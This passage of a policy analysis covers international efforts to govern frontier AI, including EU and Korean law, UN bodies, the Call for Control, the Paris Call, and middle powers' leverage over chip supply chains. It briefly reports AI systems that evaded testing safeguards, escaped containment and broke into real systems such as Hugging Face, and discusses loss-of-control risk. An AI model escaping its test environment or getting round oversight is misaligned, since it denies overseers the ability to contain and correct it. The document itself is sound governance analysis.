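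He extends his argument from systems to models using Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. It says that when a company builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The recital exempts models in purely internal use that do not affect outsiders, but says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This argument has a weakness because recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and the articles mention the market.

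The Commission's 2025 guidelines take a middle position. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a model that a company uses internally can count as being on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that checks every answer a chatbot gives to European customers would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether one that only helps design the next chatbot would.

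A Commission official addressed the break-ins in October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. No court has yet approved this interpretation. Even if one does, the Commission would be acting after an escape that testing duties are meant to prevent.

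Even on the broad reading, the Act applies only if there is some connection to the EU. If engineers in San Francisco used an unreleased model to train its successor, and nobody in the EU used either model or its output, the Act would almost certainly not apply. A company could create this situation deliberately by denying its European staff access.

The Act has some influence over that earlier work if the company later sells the new model in the EU. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale, and signatories of the code must describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. A developer that plans to sell in Europe therefore has a reason to keep records and take precautions before the sale. California's SB 53, by contrast, explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models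 internally, which California can do because the laboratories are there.

### Similar laws elsewhere

South Korea takes much the same approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in the country. Its extra safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so they cover fewer models. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly €18,000, and the government promised to impose none for at least the first year. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, also covers foreign companies that are active there.

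A company like Northlight could treat a Korean fine as a minor expense, and would comply mainly to stay on good terms with the government and its customers. But if South Korea, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom all required the same tests as the EU, leaving every market that required them would cost Northlight far more than leaving only the EU. If each country wrote its own test instead, compliance would become more expensive and a small market would be easier to skip.

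## What have the UN and leaders' declarations achieved?

Before several markets can require the same safety tests, their governments have to agree on what to test. Their efforts at the United Nations and in declarations by groups of leaders have so far produced a scientific panel, a recurring UN meeting and promises from ten companies. None of these creates a legal duty for developers, and neither of the two main declarations of 2026 appears to set a date for negotiating one.

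### What a majority can do at the United Nations

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly discuss almost any international question and make recommendations. Decisions on important questions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and others need a simple majority. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a proposal can pass with the support of much less than half the membership.

The Assembly also approves the UN's budget and can create new bodies under Article 22 of the Charter, as it did with the UN Environment Programme in 1972. It could give an AI body an office, a staff and a mandate to publish reports, even if the United States voted against it. Paying for the body would be harder, because the United States is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget and was about $2 billion behind on its payments early in 2026.

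A majority can also open treaty negotiations, as it did for the nuclear ban. The cybercrime convention may be a better guide to what would happen with AI. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up the committee that wrote it. The United States and the EU's members voted against but joined the negotiations, presumably because they did not want to leave the text to Russia. The United States did not sign the treaty when it opened for signature in October 2025. A state that leads AI development might likewise oppose negotiations, attend them, and then not join the treaty.

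The General Assembly cannot require a government to stop a training run, admit inspectors or hand over test results. The Security Council could, but both leading developer states hold vetoes there.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, by a resolution adopted without a vote. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and write a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that tests for dangerous abilities are unreliable, but its mandate does not allow it to tell governments to ban untested models. It has no power to demand documents from a company,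 and it does not deal with military AI.

The agreement of 2025 did not last. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China and most American allies voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The American position had changed a great deal since March 2024, when the United States sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI. American scientists were still appointed to the panel.

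The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI rules. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. Its mandate provides for a summary by the co-chairs, not a negotiated agreement, so the Geneva meeting could not have produced binding rules. The meeting also did not settle whether AI needs a new international institution, since two months later Norway and Finland were still asking UN members to "explore" one. In 2027 the co-chairs are due to consult governments on "common understandings", the closest the process comes to a joint decision.

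Civil society groups made a more specific proposal the same week. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) describes a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks" that four organisations, including the Red Cross federation and Stauffacher's own foundation, ICT4Peace, launched in Geneva on 6 July. The compact focuses on loss of human control over the most advanced systems and on their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm.

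The best argument for the UN bodies is that they include everyone. A UN advisory group found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the main international AI initiatives. Those countries now have a meeting they can attend and a scientific report that neither Washington nor a company wrote. Climate policy shows how such bodies can lead to law. Governments set up a scientific panel in 1988 and signed a framework convention in 1992, though the convention put no binding caps on emissions. The AI panel has a further difficulty, because the companies it studies can withhold their most important evidence.

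### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland launched their Call for Control on 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. The first list of signatories, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. In October, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) gave 20 countries and the EU. Leaders can still add their names, so any count should include its date.

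The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. No Latin American country signed. The United Kingdom, France, Japan, India and the two leading developer states did not sign either, nor did South Korea, which has its own AI law and several notable models.

The leaders made one demand each of companies, governments and UN members. They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. But only a government can make testing legally mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass such laws in their own countries.

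The demand also does not fully address the incidents that prompted it. The leaders mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards and into real computer systems. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so more testing before release would not have prevented it unless the test was better contained. Scientists asked for this three weeks later, in their letter about cutting test systems off from outside networks.

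Governments and regional organisations are to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. That access gives a country like Kenya a practical reason to sign, since it could learn what a model can do without building its own testing institute. The leaders did not say who would pay for this access.

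The leaders' final demand is that UN members build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which extra duties begin. If a Californian laboratory trained a model that could break into well-defended networks without human help, evaluators would first have to discover this and report it, which would require the company's consent or an American law. The institution would then convene states. The leaders did not set out what those states could do next, and an institution that can only convene them has no authority to stop the model's release.

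The leaders also did not define a frontier model, choose any thresholds or name the body that would measure them. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors, or only publishing a method for others to use. The text probably had to be somewhat vague for Germany, Singapore and the Emirates all to sign it. The earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions also began with loose wording, but their declarations set a date for finishing a treaty, whereas the Call for Control sets no date and does not mention a treaty.

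### The Paris Call

France, which had not been on the September list, held its own meeting on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part, many by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the scientist Yoshua Bengio. The meeting produced the Paris Call, a declaration that both governments and companies signed. It is a political text, which Government.nl lists as a "diplomatic statement" under the title *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada published the Canadian version as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

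Six states signed in Paris that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Call for Control in September. The leaders of the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone attended without signing, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but neither the United States nor China signed. No EU official was on the list of participants, although EU rules already apply to these companies in three of the six states.

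Reports differ on the number of companies because some count participants and others count signatories. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which relays the French presidency's communiqué, executives of seven companies took part. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) names ten signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also gives ten.

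Of those ten, OpenAI and Anthropic matter most, because they build frontier models. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. All three had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they were evidently willing to make voluntary promises to their own government.

In the Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say they want "tangible and immediate results" on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. ABC Color has the fullest account of what they promised.

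| Who | Promise | What its value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, developers and researchers | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Whether developers have to act on a bad result |
| All signatories | Standardised publication of non-sensitive test results in a public repository | Who decides what is sensitive |
| All signatories | Stronger early warning and reporting of serious incidents | How serious an incident must be, and how fast the report must come |
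| Developers | Public information on known risks, access for independent experts, and ways to interrupt a model | How much the experts may see, and who can order an interruption |
| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers, and clearer liability for large-scale harm | Whether parliaments pass the necessary laws |

Evaluators will focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. They are to build on the work of an existing network of government testing institutes, whose founding members in 2024 included the United States. American experts could therefore help design the tests even though their government did not sign.

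Stanciuc points out that the Paris Call lacks shared risk limits, which would be test results at which every developer had to hold a model back. Without them, two companies could run the same test, find that their models can take over a simulated power network in one attempt out of ten, and respond differently. If one delayed its release for months and the other released its model the next day and published the score, both could say they had kept their promises on evaluation.

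The French presidency is generous in saying that, for the first time, a declaration brings together commitments by AI companies to promote a coordinated international response. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had already promised to define which levels of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Seoul, like Paris, set no shared limits, because each company chose its own, but more frontier developers took part. Paris added a single text for governments and companies, and the public repository.

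The repository may turn out to be the most useful promise. If results appear in one format, insurers and large customers can compare models, and a regulator can refer to the tests in a law. Canada, for example, could make the common evaluation a condition of selling a frontier model to Canadians. The voluntary test would then become a legal requirement for selling there, and no government would have to design its own test.

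### Are voluntary declarations worth having?

Critics doubt that the promises will change what companies do. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, said the Paris Call was too weak to be effective. It had helped organise the campaign for AI red lines, so the lack of shared limits was an obvious disappointment. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* notes that the declaration has no sanctions or binding deadlines and gives no international authority the power to order a suspension. Developers would operate their own shutdown mechanisms, and even a willing developer could find it hard to stop a system running on many servers at once.

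The same article describes an unresolved dispute over access. Researchers want to examine models in depth, while companies say that too much openness would expose weaknesses and sensitive data. Both are partly right, since a detailed account of how a model finds security flaws would help attackers as well as evaluators. But a company that decides how much to show has considerable control over what evaluators can find.

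AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin, has a different objection and wants governments to enforce existing law against the companies. This is a fair point in Europe, where the AI Act already gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral similar duties if they sell models with systemic risk. A voluntary promise to do the same things adds little there, and it could distract from whether the Commission uses its powers. The argument is less persuasive elsewhere. Bahrain and Canada have no comparable law to enforce, and the Act probably does not cover a model that a Californian laboratory uses only internally.

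The organisers present their declarations as a beginning. They write in the Paris Call of laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and both texts are open to new signatories. Chatham House is more cautious, calling the September statement "just a call to action", but it thinks the statement may be a sign that middle powers are creating the tools and networks they need to coordinate.

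Momentum is hard to demonstrate after two months. The Paris meeting followed the September call quickly and added ten companies and France, but it attracted fewer governments. Germany, Australia, Singapore and 12 other countries from the first September list did not sign in Paris, though some may not have been invited. The September call also did not produce negotiations on an institution. A more convincing sign of progress would be a published set of common tests, or a law in a signatory state requiring them.

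Wide participation is a poor measure of success. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the EU, but neither accepted any limit on its laboratories as a result.

### An agency like the IAEA

Many proposals for an AI institution are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested a similar authority that could inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power.

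The nuclear agency relies on materials that inspectors can measure. A state declares its uranium, plutonium and nuclear facilities, and inspectors check its records, take samples, and use seals and cameras to see whether anything has moved. They try to detect within a set time whether about eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, has gone missing. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

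Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI. An Nvidia H100 chip can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. A site of that size needs a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. States could declare such sites, and inspectors could compare the chips' activity with the training runs that companies reported.

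A finished model is a file, so anyone who steals it can copy it onto ordinary drives, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors would also need to know what a model can do, which they cannot learn by counting chips and which can change, because a model, unlike plutonium, can become more dangerous when someone writes better software for it.

The larger difficulty for non-developer states is inspectors' access. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. If non-developer states set up a similar AI agency without the United States and China, it would have full access to countries that do almost no frontier training, but could not inspect the laboratories that do it. The IAEA also had both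 superpowers as members from the start, after an American president had proposed it.

Such an agency could still be useful if it started small, as something closer to a shared testing laboratory than to a nuclear inspectorate. It could test models that companies submitted in order to sell them in member states, and train inspectors for when the United States or China agreed to let them in.

### Regulating only the top tier

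Stauffacher's paper for ICT4Peace uses banking regulation as its model. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on extra rules for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. These banks need more capital, face tighter supervision and must have a plan for winding them up. Other banks stayed mostly under national rules. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, published its first list of banks subject to the extra rules, with 29 names.

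He would divide AI governance in a similar way. A narrow binding treaty would deal with loss of control and with biological, cyber or military misuse. A second tier of voluntary cooperation would cover test methods, incident reports and documentation. Each country would decide everything else, from content rules to industrial policy. The aim is to keep the binding part small enough that governments do not see it as a threat to their sovereignty.

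The treaty would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations that had also shown ability "well beyond the prior state of the art". The computing threshold is ten to a hundred times the EU's, so Llama 3.1, which is well above the EU threshold, would be exempt. Stauffacher expects the threshold to need regular review.

If negotiators took the capability condition literally, it would cover the first model to find a new class of security flaws but not a rival's model with the same ability three months later, because only the first would be well beyond the prior state of the art. Stauffacher's recommendations use "demonstrated frontier capabilities" instead, which works better. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would be better still, since it would also cover models no longer at the frontier.

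Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject a treaty on extreme risks unless they get access to AI in return. Otherwise, the countries that have the technology would seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up the bomb, but many developing countries feel they never received their share. Stauffacher therefore wants early, funded access to AI, including regional computing centres that several countries share and help with adapting open models to local languages. Switzerland's Apertus, a model with open weights, data and training methods, is his example of what a small country can offer.

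Banking is a helpful comparison, but it does not quite support the case for a binding treaty, because the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for banks, has no legal authority. Its members put the standards into their own law, partly because markets and other regulators distrust banks that fall short. The rules for the largest banks are therefore a good example of a quasi-binding arrangement. The United States, China and every other major banking centre also took part in that arrangement, which followed a crisis that had already cost their governments enormous sums.

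Stauffacher wants the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold and the Global Dialogue to negotiate the treaty and the access bargain. Neither body can do this under its present mandate. The panel's reports must not be prescriptive, the Dialogue does not negotiate treaties, and both exclude the military uses he wants to cover. The General Assembly could vote to change the mandates, even if the United States objected. That would give it a negotiating forum, but would not commit the United States to accept the outcome.

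### Canada's stability board and Britain's G20

Canada is interested in a lighter institution, a technology stability council, which its AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing in October. In a speech at Chatham House, he also called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI. The council's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members assess financial risks together, agree on standards and review each other's progress in applying them.

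An AI version of the financial board could start quickly because no parliament would have to ratify it. Its members could keep a joint register of incidents, agree on when a model needs closer examination and publish a list of members that had put the common tests into law. The financial board can ask American regulators about American banks because those regulators are members. Without the United States and China, the AI board's reviews would cover only the laws of states that do not lead AI development, such as rules on what companies may sell there.

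The G20 created the Financial Stability Board at its London summit in April 2009, and Britain will hold the group's presidency again in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global AI agreement. According to Libnanews (2026), he has offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute and wants AI near the top of the G20's agenda. His government is also considering a law that would require companies to report serious AI incidents.

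The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, along with India, Japan and other states missing from the September list. It works by consensus, so either the United States or China could weaken an agreement until it required nothing new. Britain may have stayed out of both declarations to keep its position as a broker, although it has not clearly said so. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. Her comment suggests that Britain will find it easier to get agreement on sharing test results than on a common rule about when to stop.

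European leaders discussed the subject again in Dublin on 13 November, at their first summit devoted to AI. They heard Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about its risks, and Estonia and Finland pressed the EU to do more about them. But most of the discussion was about adopting AI faster and investing more in it, as Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports. Ursula von der Leyen, who had signed the Call for Control in September, said she would bring the next summit a proposal to finance Europe's "technological sovereignty", which she thought would take at least €500 billion.

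## What leverage do middle powers have?

Frontier laboratories depend on chipmaking machines, chips and memory from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so those countries' governments could in principle slow frontier AI down. Trying would do them serious harm. The United States already controls much of what their companies may export, and it could retaliate with tariffs, licence rules or threats to defence ties. No government appears to have used its place in the supply chain to demand safety rules. Some researchers think middle powers should, while others would rather they used the same assets to secure access to American models or to build independent ones.

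### What they hold

These assets are in addition to access to consumer markets, which the EU already uses as leverage. The replacement times are rough estimates, based mostly on how long existing plants and machines took to build.

| Asset | Holders outside the two leading states | Time to replace | American legal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML, the only maker) | Probably a decade | Partial, through American parts and technology |
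| Leading AI chips | Taiwan (TSMC makes almost all of them) | Several years | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (two of the three main makers) | Two to four years | Yes, for sales to China |
| Silicon wafers | Japan (two companies with about half of world supply) | Several years | Little |
| Data-centre sites and power | Gulf states, Nordic countries, Canada and others | One to three years | Yes, for the chips inside |
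| Capital | Norway, Gulf states, Singapore, EU | Months, if other investors are willing | Through investment screening, not export law |
| Talent | Europe, Canada, India and others | Years to train, weeks to hire away | Partial, through rules on sharing technology with foreigners |

American export law covers a foreign product if it contains enough controlled American parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, the law also covers a foreign product if its maker used certain American technology to design or produce it. TSMC uses American design software and factory equipment, so the US government can forbid it from making advanced chips for a Chinese customer.

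Taiwan also depends on American weapons and political support, which makes its government one of the least likely to defy Washington. TSMC has begun making AI chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's leverage will weaken somewhat as those factories grow. Most states do not recognise Taiwan, so it would probably have to cooperate with a treaty without joining it.

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. If South Korea stopped exporting it, Micron could not fill the gap until it built more plants. Since December 2024, American rules have restricted sales of this memory to China, including memory made in South Korea.

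A government that exploits a chokepoint also gives buyers a reason to develop other sources of supply. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept producing, South Korean suppliers learned to make more of the chemicals themselves, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

Hosting data centres gives a country less leverage than making chipmaking machines or memory chips. The United Arab Emirates is building a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi and could threaten to cut off its electricity. But the campus depends on American chips, which need American licences, and the customers could move to another country with spare electricity. Japan's national AI project, Noetra, will also remain exposed to American jurisdiction because its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to Brookings.

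Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds roughly $2 trillion, and funds from Abu Dhabi and Singapore have invested in American AI developers. But American private investment in AI was almost $286 billion in 2025, so a developer that disliked one investor's conditions could probably find another investor. European governments may have more influence as customers. Brookings puts the EU's public purchasing at about 2 trillion euros a year, although only a small part of that could go to AI.

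Governments can't easily withhold talent because researchers can move. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers worked in the United States or China in 2022, many of them immigrants. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Such a rule could keep a Canadian researcher off a project in California, so talent gives the United States at least as much leverage as it gives Canada.

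### The Dutch machines

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the machines for mass production until 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built their own prototype. The official target was to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

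The Netherlands has already used ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines as a chokepoint against China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government blocked the first EUV sale to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure. Chinese manufacturers instead bought older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. By exposing each wafer several times, they can use DUV machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's AI chips. This method is more expensive and produces more faulty chips, so the ban held China back but did not stop it from making AI chips.

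The MATCH Act, a bill in the American Congress, would leave the Dutch with less say. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, Washington could extend its jurisdiction to foreign machines containing American technology. The bill would also end maintenance of machines already in China, where IO+ says more than 300 DUV systems are thought to be running.

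The Dutch government opposes the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could stop ASML from doing any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia) reports that he plans to ask the American administration not to enforce the bill if Congress passes it. He also said the Netherlands and the EU would consider whether countermeasures were necessary. Congress was considering adding the bill to its annual defence legislation in December.

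ASML has a lot of money at stake in China, which provided 33% of its revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The company expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, or roughly 9 billion euros on forecast sales of 44 to 45 billion. ASML might also have to choose which country's law to break, because China adopted decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

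Suppose the Dutch government refused to license exports of ASML's EUV lithography machines until American laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic accepted outside testing. The refusal would first hurt the chipmakers that buy the machines, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, which have no say over AI testing. Their existing machines would keep running, but new factories would open late, and after perhaps a year or two the supply of AI chips would grow more slowly. If ASML also stopped repairing machines and supplying spare parts, production would suffer much sooner.

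If the Dutch halted supplies of EUV machines, Washington could quickly respond by cutting off the light sources that ASML develops and makes in San Diego, without which it could not build any more machines. A halt would also hurt the United States more than China in the AI race, because China's chipmakers already work without EUV machines. American officials could therefore call the halt a gift to Beijing, which would make it harder for other allies to support. The threat gives the Dutch strong leverage only as long as they don't have to carry it out, because doing so would also severely damage ASML.

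### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

The most forceful plan comes from Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI risk. They want middle powers to form a coalition by treaty and use it to stop any country, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. They think middle powers otherwise face a "Vassal's Wager": siding with a superpower and hoping it respects their sovereignty once it has overwhelming power. This bet also depends on the superpower keeping control of its own AI.

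The agreement would work alongside a separate system for checking that nobody is building superintelligence. That system could use parts of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. States that accept the checks could trade freely with the coalition in AI hardware and services. Members would not export AI-related hardware or software to states that do not, and would restrict imports of those states' AI services. The Chemical Weapons Convention already applies similar rules to some trade in chemicals.

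Penalties would rise as a country outside the system took up more dangerous research. Members would start with tighter export controls, then move to sanctions on particular companies or people, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. They would agree in advance which research triggered which penalty, and impose the penalties together. A government considering a large training run would then know which penalty to expect, and any retaliation would fall on the whole coalition instead of on the member that acted first.

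The proposal also asks members to recognise exceptionally dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that a member could claim a right of self-defence in an extreme case. This claim would be weak under existing law. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments that accept a wider right usually limit it to attacks that are about to happen. A training run in Texas is not an attack on anyone, and an agreement among members to treat it as one would not bind the United States. Under Article 103, the Charter also prevails over other treaties.

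*Article XII*, a draft treaty clause in MIRI's If Anyone Builds It, also allows action against countries outside the treaty. Such action is a last resort, and except in emergencies, states are expected to try sanctions, visa bans and the Security Council first. But the United States and China would lead MIRI's coalition, so the most powerful states would be enforcing the rules on weaker ones. In the middle-power plan, by contrast, states that mostly lack nuclear weapons would be threatening states that have them.

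The plan would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of the world's economy and 20% of its population. The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Canada would meet the economic condition by themselves, since they produce more than a quarter of world output. But they have only about 9% of the world's people, so the coalition would also need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. India did not sign the first, much milder Call for Control, and Indonesia has joined China's AI organisation.

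### Chips in exchange for access

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts that American companies will probably build superintelligence and proposes a way for countries such as the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea to avoid becoming powerless. It argues that these countries should help the United States beat China and insist on access to frontier models in return. Their companies would pay the same prices as American ones, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

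Forethought suggests several ways to secure this access. Middle powers could host data centres for American developers, buy large stakes in the companies and use their models so widely that cutting them off would be expensive. These measures would also bring the developers more customers. The plan also relies on the allies threatening to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington refused access. Forethought admits that this is well outside what governments would now consider. Congress may punish the Netherlands for ASML's sales of older machines to China, so an offer to sell the newest ones would cause a much larger crisis.

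The United States could also abandon an agreement to exchange chips for access once it had superintelligence, because it might no longer need Dutch machines or Korean memory. Forethought therefore suggests that allies obtain "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. An American president seems very unlikely to agree to this.

As a fallback, middle powers would demand that superintelligence be built to refuse any order to crush other countries. Forethought acknowledges that such a commitment would bind the United States only if it could not retrain or replace the system, which would mean permanently handing some of its military and political power to a machine. Other governments would also struggle to verify that the United States had given up that control.

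### Clubs for building AI together

The European Council on Foreign Relations article *Capability club* proposes that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea form a club to become less dependent on the countries that lead AI development. Members would share computing power and fund joint research, partly on alternatives to today's methods in case those stop improving. Europe's planned AI computing centres, with up to 100,000 advanced chips, would be open to other members that paid a contribution and offered access to their own facilities. The club would also give poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese products.

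ECFR would leave regulation for later, saying that most middle powers care more about innovation for now and citing Japan's AI law and India's light rules. A club might therefore attract few members if it imposed safety duties from the start, but it might never add them if it began by sharing computers.

Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries share the parts of AI that need scale, such as large training runs, and keep control of how they use the results. The countries would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where American companies are less established and buyers may distrust Chinese suppliers. Governments would commit a fixed share of their purchasing to the project and open their tenders to each other's companies. Members would get access in proportion to what they contributed, and a supermajority would approve large spending decisions,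 so no single member could block them.

Brookings estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds could plausibly provide tens of billions. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a balance sheet and customers with binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

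These plans have three aims. Conjecture and ControlAI want restraint, Forethought wants access, and ECFR and Brookings want independence. A government can combine some of these aims, but it cannot use the same leverage for more than one. If South Korea promised to keep supplying memory in return for access to American models, it could not also withhold memory to stop those models being trained. If a club of middle powers succeeded, it might create another frontier developer, which would make restraint harder to negotiate.

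### Retaliation and defection

The plan to prevent superintelligence would be the hardest test of the members' unity. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls it an "admirably honest account" of what restraint would take, but thinks governments could never be persuaded to adopt it. A country that joins has no way to back out gradually, and can expect a generous reward from Washington if it defects. Leicht agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage over AI development. He thinks using it would be "economically suicidal", though desperate governments might do it anyway.

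Leicht also thinks such plans backfire. Publicly trying to constrain the United States from abroad makes American politicians more hostile to international rules, and opponents can dismiss American safety advocates as importers of European regulation. Safety advocates in the middle powers lose influence because they seem to put a global mission ahead of the national interest. Leicht would rather they worked on defences against AI misuse and on their own countries' economic plans.

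According to Brookings, the United States could retaliate with licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security ties and trade measures on semiconductors. Brookings expects some reaction even to its own cautious plan. It advises members to keep stocks of chips, buy from several suppliers and make sure they can move work between cloud providers. These precautions would help in a short dispute but would not make up for years without American chips.

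China can retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared losing the company's technology. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and within weeks carmakers in several countries were warning of shortages. The export block was enough to make the Dutch government suspend its order in November, even though the chips were cheap and simple.

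One of the plan's authors accepts that the first version did not deal properly with American pressure on individual members. He suggests very heavy penalties for leaving, but these would also make it riskier to join, particularly for a country whose government might change at the next election. He also argues that a government would be difficult to bribe if it believed that an American victory in the AI race would end its independence. That is plausible, but few governments behave as if they expect that outcome.

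If the United States and China thought superintelligence was only a few years away, they might accept enormous economic losses to get there first. The author thinks sanctions could still slow them down and give middle powers time to organise a military deterrent. Those who proposed the plan say it depends on acting early, before AI systems do most AI research.

MIRI argues that a partial coalition can succeed if it controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Middle powers could control much of the supply of chips and factories, at least until other suppliers replaced them, but American companies own most of the world's AI cloud capacity. MIRI's argument is therefore a stronger case for a coalition that includes the United States than for one that tries to constrain it.

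### A simple model of joining

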